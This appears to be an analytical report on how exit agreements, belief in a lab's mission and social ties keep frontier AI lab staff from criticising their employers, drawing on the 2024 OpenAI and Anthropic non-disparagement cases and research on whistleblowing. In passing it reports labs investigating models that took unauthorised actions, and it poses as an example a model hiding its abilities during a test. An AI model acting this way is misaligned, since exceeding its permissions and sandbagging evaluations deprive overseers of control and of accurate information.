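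Unclear wording matters more when the penalty has no limit. A departing employee who broke these promises was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". OpenAI was then worth about $80 billion, so a loss of 0.1% of its value would have been $80 million. A court seems very unlikely to award that much over a blog post, but a cautious person with a family might still decide not to write one. Arbitration makes the risk harder to judge from outside because the hearings are usually private. Even if court records show no lawsuits against critics, the company may have pursued some in arbitration.

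An exception for regulators should let employees report to them without asking permission, giving notice, or giving up any reward the law offers. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator that OpenAI's agreements did not meet this standard. Even a good exception doesn't cover someone who wants to talk to a journalist, an outside safety tester, or a government institute with no regulatory powers.

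Mutual non-disparagement clauses are often fairer to the person signing, since the company also promises not to disparage them. But they are harder to undo, because a company that releases the employee may want to be released too. Senior people are the most likely to negotiate these clauses, so those who know most about a lab may stay bound the longest.

### OpenAI in May 2024

The terms became public after researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 and refused to sign. He had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI systems generally smarter than people). His refusal put at risk equity reportedly worth nearly $2 million.

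A forum user, simeon_c, suggested that donors might compensate Kokotajlo, who answered that the equity would probably have been at least 85% of his family's net worth, counting the equity itself. If the equity was worth $2 million, the family would have had roughly $350,000 without it. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise the company later, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality agreement from when he joined still bound him, so his refusal left him free to give opinions and discuss public facts, but not to reveal what he had seen at work.

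In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published by the news site Vox on 17 May, Piper (2024) reported the lifetime ban on criticism and the threat to vested equity. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

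Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised the next day. He confirmed that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and that he should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

Piper's second report for Vox, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents that made those accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter saying that departing employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the company that handled staff equity, dated 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his.

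Those incorporation documents gave OpenAI several ways to punish people who left. Departing employees would lose their units if they didn't sign a release within 60 days. The company could also reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and could choose who took part in tender offers. The power over dismissed staff may have mattered most to current employees, because if dismissed they could have lost all the vested equity they hadn't yet sold.

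OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the terms they joined under allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week, OpenAI sent an email insisting on the seven days. It told another, who asked for two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed. When one man hired a lawyer and still didn't sign, the company changed its threat and told him that without a signature he couldn't take part in future tender offers.

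A contract normally requires each side to give something, but in return for signing, OpenAI only let departing employees keep equity they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so the signatures are better evidence of responsibility than of knowledge. It is harder to explain why Lightcap's signature appears on papers of this kind from as late as 29 April 2024, around or after the time when, by Kwon's account, the team had noticed the problem. In assessing the lab, though, what Altman knew matters less than the fact that several senior people signed these terms over several years and nobody stopped them.

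### What the release emails left open

OpenAI announced that it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, unless the promise was mutual. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the releases covered "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI also said it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not the person had signed. On those terms, Kokotajlo should have kept his equity, though he could not have known that when he refused to sign.

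The emails varied. In one version, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", though a company can later change its intentions. Another version did release the recipient, but only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms (non-solicitation is a promise not to recruit former colleagues or pursue the company's clients). Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, pointed out that her original agreement required both sides to sign any change, so the legal status of an email was unclear.

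One former employee wanted to announce that the company had released them from the agreement, but realised that their promise of secrecy might still forbid them from admitting that the agreement had existed. They wrote to the company for permission and got it, but others may not have thought to ask.

OpenAI also kept its power over tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That would reassure someone who had joined a competitor, but not the man who had been threatened with exclusion for refusing to sign, or anyone who planned to criticise the company.

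The agreements came up again in April 2025, when twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The brief mainly accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that one of the twelve, Todor Markov, also declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements. OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegation. Markov worked for Anthropic by then, which is a reason to treat his claim with some caution, but much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, and he told Goldman he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. The judge refused the brief because its factual claims did not help with the legal questions before her, so she never examined Markov's accusation.

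### Anthropic in July 2024

The Anthropic case began with a comment on LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, wrote that he knew from private sources that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He didn't know of any threat to vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in early July 2024 that the company had never tied such promises to vested equity. He said its severance agreements had included standard non-disparagement terms by default, as had some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had been removing these terms since 1 June because using them routinely conflicted with its mission. He added that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was free to say so, and that the company would not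 enforce it against people who raised safety concerns.

Severance is money a company pays someone who leaves, usually after dismissing them or laying them off. A person who turns it down is no worse off than before the offer, whereas people leaving OpenAI stood to lose what they already had. This is the main difference between the two cases, and a big one. But nobody outside the company knows how many people signed at Anthropic or how much they were offered. A year's pay could be very hard for someone without a new job to refuse.

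Anthropic's first account of whether people could disclose their non-disparagement agreements was misleading. McCandlish wrote that some of the old agreements had been "unclear" on this. Habryka replied that the ones he had seen clearly forbade disclosure, and a former employee who had left in mid-2022 confirmed that their own agreement did too. McCandlish then said that Anthropic was not denying that it had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, and that everyone was now free to talk about them. The former employee guessed that McCandlish hadn't known about the agreements that explicitly required secrecy, and thought Anthropic hadn't behaved that badly overall.

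The promise not to enforce covered safety concerns but did not address other criticism, so someone who thought Anthropic was misleading its customers, for example, could not be sure of being covered. The former employee received a full release, and a second person who had left in mid-2023 said they had never been offered such an agreement. McCandlish added that Anthropic would keep honouring its mutual agreements, so, as at OpenAI, the release may not have applied to the most senior leavers.

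OpenAI and Anthropic changed their terms, or at least announced the change, only after outsiders had found out about the terms. Anthropic was already removing the clauses a month before McCandlish's post, but it had started about two weeks after the first report about OpenAI.

### Why companies ask for these promises

Labs have good reasons to keep some things secret. A description of how a model was trained could save a competitor months of work, and leaking an unfixed security flaw or a method for getting dangerous instructions out of a model could hurt people. A researcher commenting on simeon_c's post had signed OpenAI confidentiality agreements about three times, for a month's work there, an event and a talk. He thought signing them was reasonable because they didn't stop him from discussing what he had learned elsewhere. Habryka replied that many people find the legal limits so hard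 to judge that they avoid talking about the organisation at all.

In severance agreements, the case for non-disparagement is that a dismissed employee may have a one-sided view of what happened, which the company often can't correct in public without exposing other staff or inviting a lawsuit. The company would rather pay for silence. It may also want to keep the amount secret so that the next person to leave doesn't demand the same. One startup founder who defended Anthropic had received severance templates from an investor and a law firm, and both contained non-disparagement and secrecy clauses. Companies may well have copied these terms without much thought.

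Narrower terms would meet most of these needs. A company can protect its technical secrets without banning criticism, and it can keep the size of a payment confidential while letting the person disclose that they promised not to criticise the company. If it wants to avoid a public quarrel over a dismissal, it can limit the promise to that dismissal. These needs do little to justify a clause that still stops a former employee from commenting on a model released years later.

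### The terms in force at the end of 2026

The promises made in 2024 were about the standard templates of the time and don't show what a particular person signed in 2026. OpenAI has also reorganised its for-profit arm since 2024, so a reviewer needs the current equity documents and should check whether they keep the 2023 papers' powers over dismissed staff and tender offers.

Much less is public about other labs' contracts. In the discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one former OpenAI employee said they also had a non-solicitation clause with Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent. They called it "way more normal", and it had an end date. Meta's and xAI's separation papers have had far less scrutiny than OpenAI's, but that doesn't show that their terms are milder.

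At OpenAI, confidentiality now looks like the bigger risk to a current employee. The company dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. It said they had broken policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident. Another, Mikita Balesni, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it outside, according to the researchers' letter.

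The public facts don't settle who is right. But a company can drop every non-disparagement clause it has and still dismiss people under a confidentiality policy, and the two sides will argue about what counted as sensitive. A reviewer should find out whether the policy specifies in advance what staff may share with outside evaluators, and who decides in doubtful cases. It would also help to know how the company has treated people who shared similar material for a commercial purpose. If it only warned them, the policy probably doesn't fully explain the dismissal.

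We can learn little about exit terms from Jacob Coxon, a prominent critic in 2026 who resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. He had worked there for four months and, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, staff had to stay for six before any equity vested. He therefore had no vested Anthropic equity for an exit agreement to threaten. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so of the two companies, OpenAI was the one that could have had a financial hold over him.

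A reviewer inside a lab should ask for these things:

- every version of the exit and severance papers that the company has used, with dates
- the number of people who received each version, signed it or refused
- the text of any release, and the list of people it went to
- the number of mutual agreements still in force, and the seniority of the people under them
- every letter or email in which the company reminded a former employee of their obligations

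The last item matters because companies can frighten people without suing them. A reviewer without access can ask former employees whether they are free to say they are under no such agreement. A refusal to answer isn't proof of an agreement, but if nine people from one team say yes and the tenth avoids the question, the reviewer has reason to ask that person again.

### Did the clauses keep people quiet?

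*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* compiled a list of former staff and estimated that over 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements. Only five, about 1%, had publicly reported being released. Several people on the list worked in AI policy or safety testing, including at the US and UK government institutes. The authors argued that nobody could credibly judge OpenAI while under a secret duty not to criticise it. They invited people who were free to criticise the company to say so, so that the silence of the others would be noticeable. They borrowed the idea from "warrant canaries", notices that companies take down from their websites after receiving a secret government order.

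The 500 is closer to an upper limit than an exact count, because several people on the list soon wrote in to say that they had never signed or had never been asked to. The five is also a poor measure of how many people OpenAI released. Piper said in the discussion that about half a dozen former employees she had already been in touch with had all since told her they were free. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from those with mutual agreements. People with mutual agreements included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI. People who signed before 2019 did not always get an email, but could get a release by asking.

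Hilton thought people released from the agreements might have said nothing because they wanted to avoid controversy or worried that the company could still retaliate in other ways. He said many didn't want to criticise their old employer anyway, so they didn't think their release was worth mentioning. He called the agreements highly inappropriate, but doubted that they had much effect on official work in policy or safety testing, where people usually avoid attacking particular companies anyway. Since suing a critic would have looked terrible for OpenAI, he thought the effect depended on how constrained each person felt. Some might have felt strongly constrained, while others might never have noticed the clause.

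One reply to Hilton was that outsiders can't see how constrained a person feels, so a secret conflict of interest damages trust even if it doesn't change what the person does. That seems right about trust, but it doesn't show that the clause caused the silence.

Barnes gave the most useful account from someone who had signed. She couldn't remember ever worrying about financial penalties, and had assumed that the non-disparagement clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. The clause probably still affected her somewhat, because she wanted labs to see her as someone who keeps her word. But she thought other things held people back more. Confidentiality agreements already covered anything they had seen inside, so the clause mattered only for criticism based on public facts. Labs also had informal power over critics, since they could become less willing to collaborate, make life harder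 for a critic's colleagues, or enforce confidentiality rules more strictly. And many researchers wanted to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

Barnes's account fits the events of 2026 well, since a dispute over confidentiality ended three careers at OpenAI. But it is one person's account, and her position was unusual. She had sold all her OpenAI equity the year before and had never realised that the company might be able to cancel it. Someone with $2 million in unsold units and a letter threatening to cancel them might have ranked these forces differently. METR also depends on labs' cooperation, so the labs' informal power would matter more to her than to someone who had left the field.

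If the clauses had been the main thing holding back a large number of critics, many should have come forward after the release in May 2024. Some did, and within weeks former OpenAI staff signed an open letter about the right to warn the public. The brief of April 2025 had twelve names on it. But Kokotajlo had never signed an exit agreement, and Gretchen Krueger, another of the twelve, had said that she wasn't subject to one, so the clause can have held back at most ten of them. Those ten included people who had worked directly on safety, but they were a small part of several hundred. This is a rough test, because the scandal gave people a new reason to speak just as the release removed an obstacle.

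Better evidence comes from outside AI. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) studied three state laws that stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. California's law took effect in January 2019 and also applied to agreements people had already signed. New Jersey's followed that March, and Illinois's in January 2020. The study used reviews from the website Glassdoor, where current and former staff rate employers anonymously.

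The researchers couldn't see which reviewers had signed an agreement, but they knew how common the agreements were in each industry, from 41% of workers in construction to 70% in professional and technical services. They could therefore compare how ratings changed in industries that use many agreements and industries that use few, and then check whether that gap was larger in states that had changed the law. As an invented example, suppose that after the law changes, average ratings fall by 0.30 points in industries that use many agreements and by 0.10 in industries that use few, while in states with no new law they fall by 0.08 and 0.03. The gap is 0.20 points in the states with the new law and 0.05 in the others, so the estimated effect of the law is the difference, 0.15 points. A general change of mood in California would affect both kinds of industry there, so it would mostly cancel out.

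Ratings fell by about 5% in an industry with average use of the agreements. The section of reviews on the employer's faults grew 8% longer, and mentions of harassment and bullying rose 22%. Reviewers became about 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests that they were less afraid of being identified. Complaints to the federal agencies for workplace discrimination and safety also rose. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives similar results from the version published that year. Ratings fell about 6%, mentions of harassment rose 24%, and the length of the section on good points didn't change. That last result is a useful check, because if reviewers had simply been writing more, that section would have grown too.

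Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found a similar pattern in the press. After states weakened non-disclosure agreements, affected firms got more news coverage than comparison firms, and its tone became more negative. The increase was concentrated in large firms that the media already followed closely, a description that fits the frontier labs.

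These studies are strong evidence that such contracts affect what people say, though part of the effect may come from publicity. Sockin and colleagues attributed 20% to 30% of the change in ratings and in concealment to news coverage of the agreements around the time the laws passed. Their measure combined confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses, so it can't show whether Barnes was right about which matters more. The laws also freed people to describe unlawful treatment at work, mostly in anonymous reviews. But a lab researcher with a safety concern often wants to describe something lawful, and so few people may know about it that the researcher could be identified even when speaking anonymously.

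## Judging the effect of belief in the mission

An employee with savings and no gag clause may still say nothing, because they believe in the lab's mission and would lose work they care about if they were fired. Belief can also lead people to speak up, since someone who joined to make AI safe has more reason than most to object when the lab does something dangerous. Research on other workplaces supports both effects.

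### Commitment and silence

Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The call of the wild*, interviewed American zookeepers and found that the idea of a calling, in something like the old Protestant sense of a duty, was central to how the keepers saw their work. They then surveyed keepers at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. According to the abstract (reprinted in Peter, 2011), keepers with a sense of calling found more meaning in their work and were more likely to sacrifice pay, personal time and comfort for it.

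It is therefore plausible that devoted staff will tolerate conditions that would make others leave. But the keepers also held their zoo to a higher standard, which gave them more to complain about. Like Kanter's work on communes, the study is better evidence on why people stay than on why they keep quiet.

Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, studied something closer to silence: misconduct that employees commit for their employer's benefit, such as hiding a product's fault from a customer. They expected people who identified strongly with their employer to do more of it. In two field studies, the effect depended on a second belief, that people should repay good treatment. Employees who identified with the company and held this belief were more likely to commit such misconduct, so the study doesn't show that identification alone is enough.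 By extension, employees who believe in a lab's mission might be more likely to stay silent if the lab treats them generously.

One of the researchers, John Bingham, told his university's news service, BYU News, that Enron had been "a classic example of a high-functioning, high-mission, strong-values organization". KSL's *Professor* reported that the researchers still advised managers to keep encouraging staff to identify with the company, and to remember that employees may think the company wants misconduct.

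*Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of the harms of strong identification, cites a 1998 paper for the claim that people whose needs come to depend almost entirely on belonging to the organisation may suppress their disagreement. This is an extreme case, and an assessor shouldn't assume it applies to everyone who likes their job.

### Commitment and dissent

The psychologist Dominic Packer argued the opposite in 2008 with his normative conflict model. It describes members who notice that their group's behaviour falls short of another standard they care about. Weakly attached members have little reason to fight over this and can keep quiet or leave. Strongly attached members who think the group is harming itself are likely to object, because they want it to do better. Packer reported this pattern in a 2009 paper, *Avoiding groupthink*. In later experiments, strongly attached members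 were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm the group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals.

In a student study, *Applying the Normative Conflict Model to Organizational Deviance*, Gutworth (2013) applied the model to the workplace. Employees who saw a gap between their group's norms and better ones might break the group's norms either constructively or destructively, depending on how emotionally committed they were to their employer.

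Whether devoted staff object depends largely on what they would count as harm to the lab. If they think the lab exists to prevent a catastrophe, a rushed safety test damages that purpose, and the model predicts that the most devoted people will object. If they think it exists to reach powerful AI before a rival does, the objection itself looks harmful. Two labs could therefore have equally devoted staff and very different amounts of dissent. Dissenters who act out of loyalty may still be treated badly. *Redefining Loyalty* (2026), a manuscript on how groups judge dissenters, cites earlier research in which groups vilified members as traitors for breaking with group norms.

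A much larger study, *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019), used a 2010 survey answered by 42,020 US federal employees, 58% of those invited. Of these, 3,770 said they had seen, or had direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity in their agency during the past year. The researchers compared the 1,764 who reported it to someone able to act with the 1,312 who didn't report it at all. They left out the rest, most of whom had told only friends, family or co-workers.

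They tested 14 possible influences, each measured by averaging several survey answers. Concern for others had the strongest association with reporting. Each extra point on its five-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32. Each extra point of loyalty, measured on a four-point scale, multiplied the odds by 0.88. About 57% of the people compared had reported what they saw. Starting from that rate, one more point of concern for others corresponds to about 64% reporting, and one more point of loyalty to about 54%.

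The loyalty score came from asking how far people would worry about getting someone in trouble, hurting the agency's reputation, spoiling relations with co-workers or seeming disloyal. Many of these worries are about the social consequences of speaking up and have little to do with belief in the agency's purpose. The score for concern for others included finding public service meaningful and being prepared to make "enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency". An employee who believed in the agency's public mission would probably have scored high on this second measure, which was the one associated with speaking up. For a lab, the study is therefore better evidence that attachment to colleagues keeps people quiet than that belief in a mission does.

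People answered the survey after the event, so those who had reported wrongdoing may have described themselves as more public-spirited to match what they had done. The association with loyalty also became borderline once the researchers allowed for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost. Most of the wrongdoing was waste, and only 4% involved a danger to public health or safety.

In a second study, of 150 American workers, Dungan and colleagues addressed the hindsight problem by asking about values before mentioning whistleblowing. Of the 14 influences, only concern for others and loyalty predicted willingness to report, again in opposite directions. This time, however, the researchers measured only what people said they would do.

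Experiments give better evidence of cause. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) reports five studies, which found that people who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to blow the whistle. Prompting people to favour fairness also increased actual reporting in an online marketplace. But Dungan and colleagues cite another experiment in which prompting people to think about loyalty made them more willing to report wrongdoing. Packer's model would explain the difference if those people thought reporting served the group.

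### The argument for staying

Belief in a frontier lab's mission usually comes with the argument that somebody is going to build extremely powerful AI, and that it would be better for a careful developer to do it than a careless one. By this reasoning, criticism that slows the careful developer helps its rivals, and a worried employee who resigns loses their influence and leaves the job to someone less worried.

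The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thought no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safely, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any company try, including Anthropic.

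He joined anyway, because he thought labs could do some useful things better than outsiders can. They can study the newest models, show the public when those models behave alarmingly, and use their influence to support regulation. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do this. He also thought that one person's work there could do good even if the company did harm overall, so an employee who loses faith in the lab can still have a reason to stay.

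The argument holds only under certain conditions, and an assessor can look for evidence against each.

| What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The lab acts more carefully than its rivals | It releases models after similar or weaker tests |
| Rivals would move about as fast without it | Its releases prompt them to speed up |
| Criticism would slow this lab and not the others | The criticism leads to rules that bind all of them |
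| Staying gives the employee influence | They can't name a decision they changed |
| They would use it when that was costly | They always save it for a more important fight |

Carlsmith had doubts about the last of these as it applied to the company. He was wary of any case for Anthropic that relied on it doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

Suppose a hypothetical employee thinks their lab and a rival are equally likely to build superintelligence first. They put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if their lab wins and 25% if the rival does, so the overall risk is 22.5%. Publishing a safety problem would cut their lab's chance of winning from 50% to 40%, which would raise the overall risk to 23% if nothing else changed. To keep the overall risk at 22.5%, the disclosure would also have to reduce the chance of catastrophe if their lab wins from 20% to 18.75%.

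If the risks were 60% and 65%, the disclosure would still have to make the lab safer by 1.25 points, because the calculation depends on the gap between the two labs' risks, not on how high they are. The argument can therefore justify staying at any level of risk. Bad news about AI in general doesn't weaken it as long as the rival looks worse, and an alarming result may even strengthen it by making it seem more important to have careful people inside.

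The gap between the two labs' risks matters a great deal. If the employee put the rival's risk at 40% and their own lab's at 20%, the disclosure would have to make their lab safer by 5 points. People who think their lab is far better than its competitors therefore need the most persuading to criticise it, even if they are very frightened of what it is building. When they think a disclosure would increase the overall risk, B in the rule for speaking is negative. Protecting their equity and job won't change that, though they may still speak from a sense of duty.

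The example assumes that someone will win the race whatever happens. If criticism leads to limits on every lab, it no longer gives the rival an advantage. Carlsmith thought that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else might build it anyway, and that the answer in principle was to stop everyone until they knew how to build it safely.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. A believer in the mission could sign that letter without feeling they were helping a competitor. Staff who support limits on the whole industry but never criticise a particular decision by their own employer are behaving as we would expect if the argument is right.

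### What believers have said in public

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until he left on 9 February 2026. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reprinted his resignation letter in full. In it, he praised his colleagues' kindness and their willingness to make difficult decisions. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said he had seen this in himself, in society and in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He hoped to study poetry and devote himself to "courageous speech".

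Sharma's letter is good evidence that a senior safety researcher felt such pressure, but weak evidence that it had kept him quiet until he left. He named no decision that Anthropic had got wrong, so outsiders can't check what the pressures were or whether the company gave in to them. He was proud of his work on "internal transparency mechanisms" and may have raised his concerns inside the company long before he left. His vagueness could come from confidentiality, affection for his colleagues, or having no specific accusation to make.

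Two current Anthropic employees were blunter that September, after Coxon resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Nolan, Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

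These statements are evidence against the idea that belief in the mission silences everyone at Anthropic. Both men spoke under their own names while the company was preparing to go public. However, Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, so an employee can call AI dangerous without contradicting it. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan comes closer to dissent. The evidence would be even stronger if a current employee said publicly that Anthropic should not have released a particular model, and kept their standing afterwards.

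### Testing for mission pressure

An assessor can begin by asking staff, in private, to name a finding that would make them object and one that would make them leave. Each answer has to be specific enough that everyone would know if it happened. "If a model hid its abilities during a test and we released it without finding out why" is specific enough, but "if it got too dangerous" is not. The assessor should then ask whether the answer changes if a rival has the same finding and carries on. If it does, the employee's limit depends on the least careful company in the industry. The assessor can also record the answers with their dates and ask again a year later, because people can shift their limits gradually without noticing.

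Carlsmith partly passes this test. Before joining Anthropic, he agreed with the company that he would need approval only for public writing about his work there. He said he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he could not write what he wanted, and he planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably. He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race. A reader then asked what conditions would make that right, and an assessor should ask the lab's leaders the same question.

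Many people in ordinary jobs couldn't say what would make them resign, so it means little if one person can't. It means more if nobody on a safety team can, or if people can say what would make them object but not what would make them leave.

The assessor should next examine whether the lab treats dissent as service to the mission. A values statement that welcomes disagreement isn't enough evidence, so the assessor should pick several past objections, including some that managers rejected, and find out how managers answered them and what work the objectors did next. Replies to the substance of an objection are a good sign, but managers who asked why the objector wanted to help a competitor were using the mission to shut the discussion down.

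How staff phrase an objection may also matter, because some phrasing makes dissent sound loyal. One commenter under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* suggested that employees with equity could be more persuasive inside a company, because they could admit that caution would cost them money too and say "we gotta do what's right".

The hardest test for a company is whether it keeps to its stated stopping conditions under commercial pressure. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, two weeks after Sharma left, though he didn't mention the policy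 in his letter.

Anthropic justified dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development with the employee's argument for staying, applied to a whole company. Anthropic argued in its new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that passage and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

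The change can reasonably be defended on the grounds that a modest promise a company will keep is better than a grand one it would break, and that Anthropic changed the policy openly. A board member described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company can also stop training without having promised to. Nolan reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to pause training in 2026 while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions. But when the company decides case by case, employees can't know in advance what would make it stop, and they have a weaker basis for arguing that it should.

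An assessor should compare every version of such a policy with the dates of the lab's major models. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July. A revision made long before a model reaches a limit may be ordinary maintenance. If the company loosens a limit just as a model is about to reach it, commercial pressure is a much more likely explanation.

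### When staff simply agree

People who defend their lab may have thought about it carefully and concluded that it is right. Others already held their views when they joined. Carlsmith, for example, had published his main views on AI risk before he joined Anthropic. One reader said his post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", and accused him of contorting his reasoning to justify taking the job. Another replied that he had simply weighed the objections differently. If an assessor treats every such disagreement as a sign of indoctrination, the charge becomes impossible to disprove, and staff will soon stop talking to the assessor.

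The assessor can learn more from how people's views change. Carlsmith saw some risk that his own views would shift because he thought people easily absorb the opinions around them, but he refused to promise that he would learn nothing from his new colleagues. The assessor can compare what people wrote before they joined with what they think two years later, and do the same for similar people who went to work elsewhere. It also matters which views changed. A researcher who now thinks current models are easier to control may have learned that from experiments outsiders haven't seen. If the same researcher has also come to believe that only their own employer can be trusted with the next model, the assessor should ask what the researcher has seen of the other labs.

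## Judging the effect of friendships, community and a small job market

A researcher who thinks a release is dangerous may have savings, a harmless contract and no doubts about the mission, and still have to criticise a close friend's work. At a frontier lab, that friend may also be a housemate, a future co-author or the person who reads the researcher's next job application. This overlap of a job with friendships, household, community and future work is social enmeshment. It adds to S, the social harm in the rule for speaking, and some of it also adds to L, the loss from retaliation.

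As with money, an assessor has to separate what anyone loses by leaving from what only a critic loses.

| What is at stake | After leaving quietly | After criticising the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Friends at work | The person sees less of them | Some may take the criticism personally |
| Colleagues still inside | They lose an ally | Managers may trust them less |
| Models and collaborators | Access ends, unless the next job restores it | The lab may also refuse joint work |
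| Reputation in the field | Usually unharmed | Employers may fear a repeat |
| A partner or housemate at the lab | Little changes | Their standing at work may suffer |
| A work visa | The person needs a new sponsor | Fewer sponsors may be willing |

A manager who can't punish someone who has left can still give that person's old team the worst projects. This is part of the informal power that Barnes described in the discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*.

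Visas mainly make dismissal more harmful. Someone on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A citizen who loses a job over a safety complaint can spend six months looking for another, but a visa holder needs an employer who will hire quickly and file the papers, and their family may have to leave with them. There is almost no public evidence on whether this has kept anyone at a lab from speaking up, partly because anyone it did silence would be unlikely to say so.

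A bad reputation does more damage where there are few employers. Suppose a safety researcher can apply to five organisations, each with a 30% chance of making an offer. The chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If speaking out cuts each chance to 20%, the total falls to 67%. With twenty possible employers, the same cut would only reduce it from 99.9% to 98.8%. An engineer who would be happy working on search engines probably has twenty possible employers, while someone who only wants to test frontier models for dangerous abilities may have five. The calculation treats each employer's decision as independent, but in a small field employers ask one another about candidates, so one bad reference can hurt a candidate's chances with several of them.

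### Embedded employees often speak more

*Why People Stay* (Mitchell, Holtom and colleagues, 2001) introduced the term "job embeddedness" for the ties that keep people in a job. It has three parts. Links are connections to people and groups, fit is how well the job and the place suit the person, and sacrifice is what the person would give up by leaving, from colleagues to stock options. Each part exists both at work and outside it. For example, a person may love working at IBM but hate living in New York.

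Earlier research focused on attitudes such as job satisfaction, which explained only about 4% to 5% of the variation in who quit. Embeddedness predicted quitting even after Mitchell and colleagues controlled for satisfaction, commitment, job alternatives and job search. Mitchell later told University of Washington Magazine that the people who stay are often stuck.

Most studies of voice have found that stuck people speak up more, though one might expect them to keep quiet. *Decoding Job Embeddedness*, a meta-analysis of 250 articles, found a correlation of 0.38 between embeddedness at work and voice. If both follow a bell curve, about 62% of the more embedded half of a workforce would also be in the more outspoken half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

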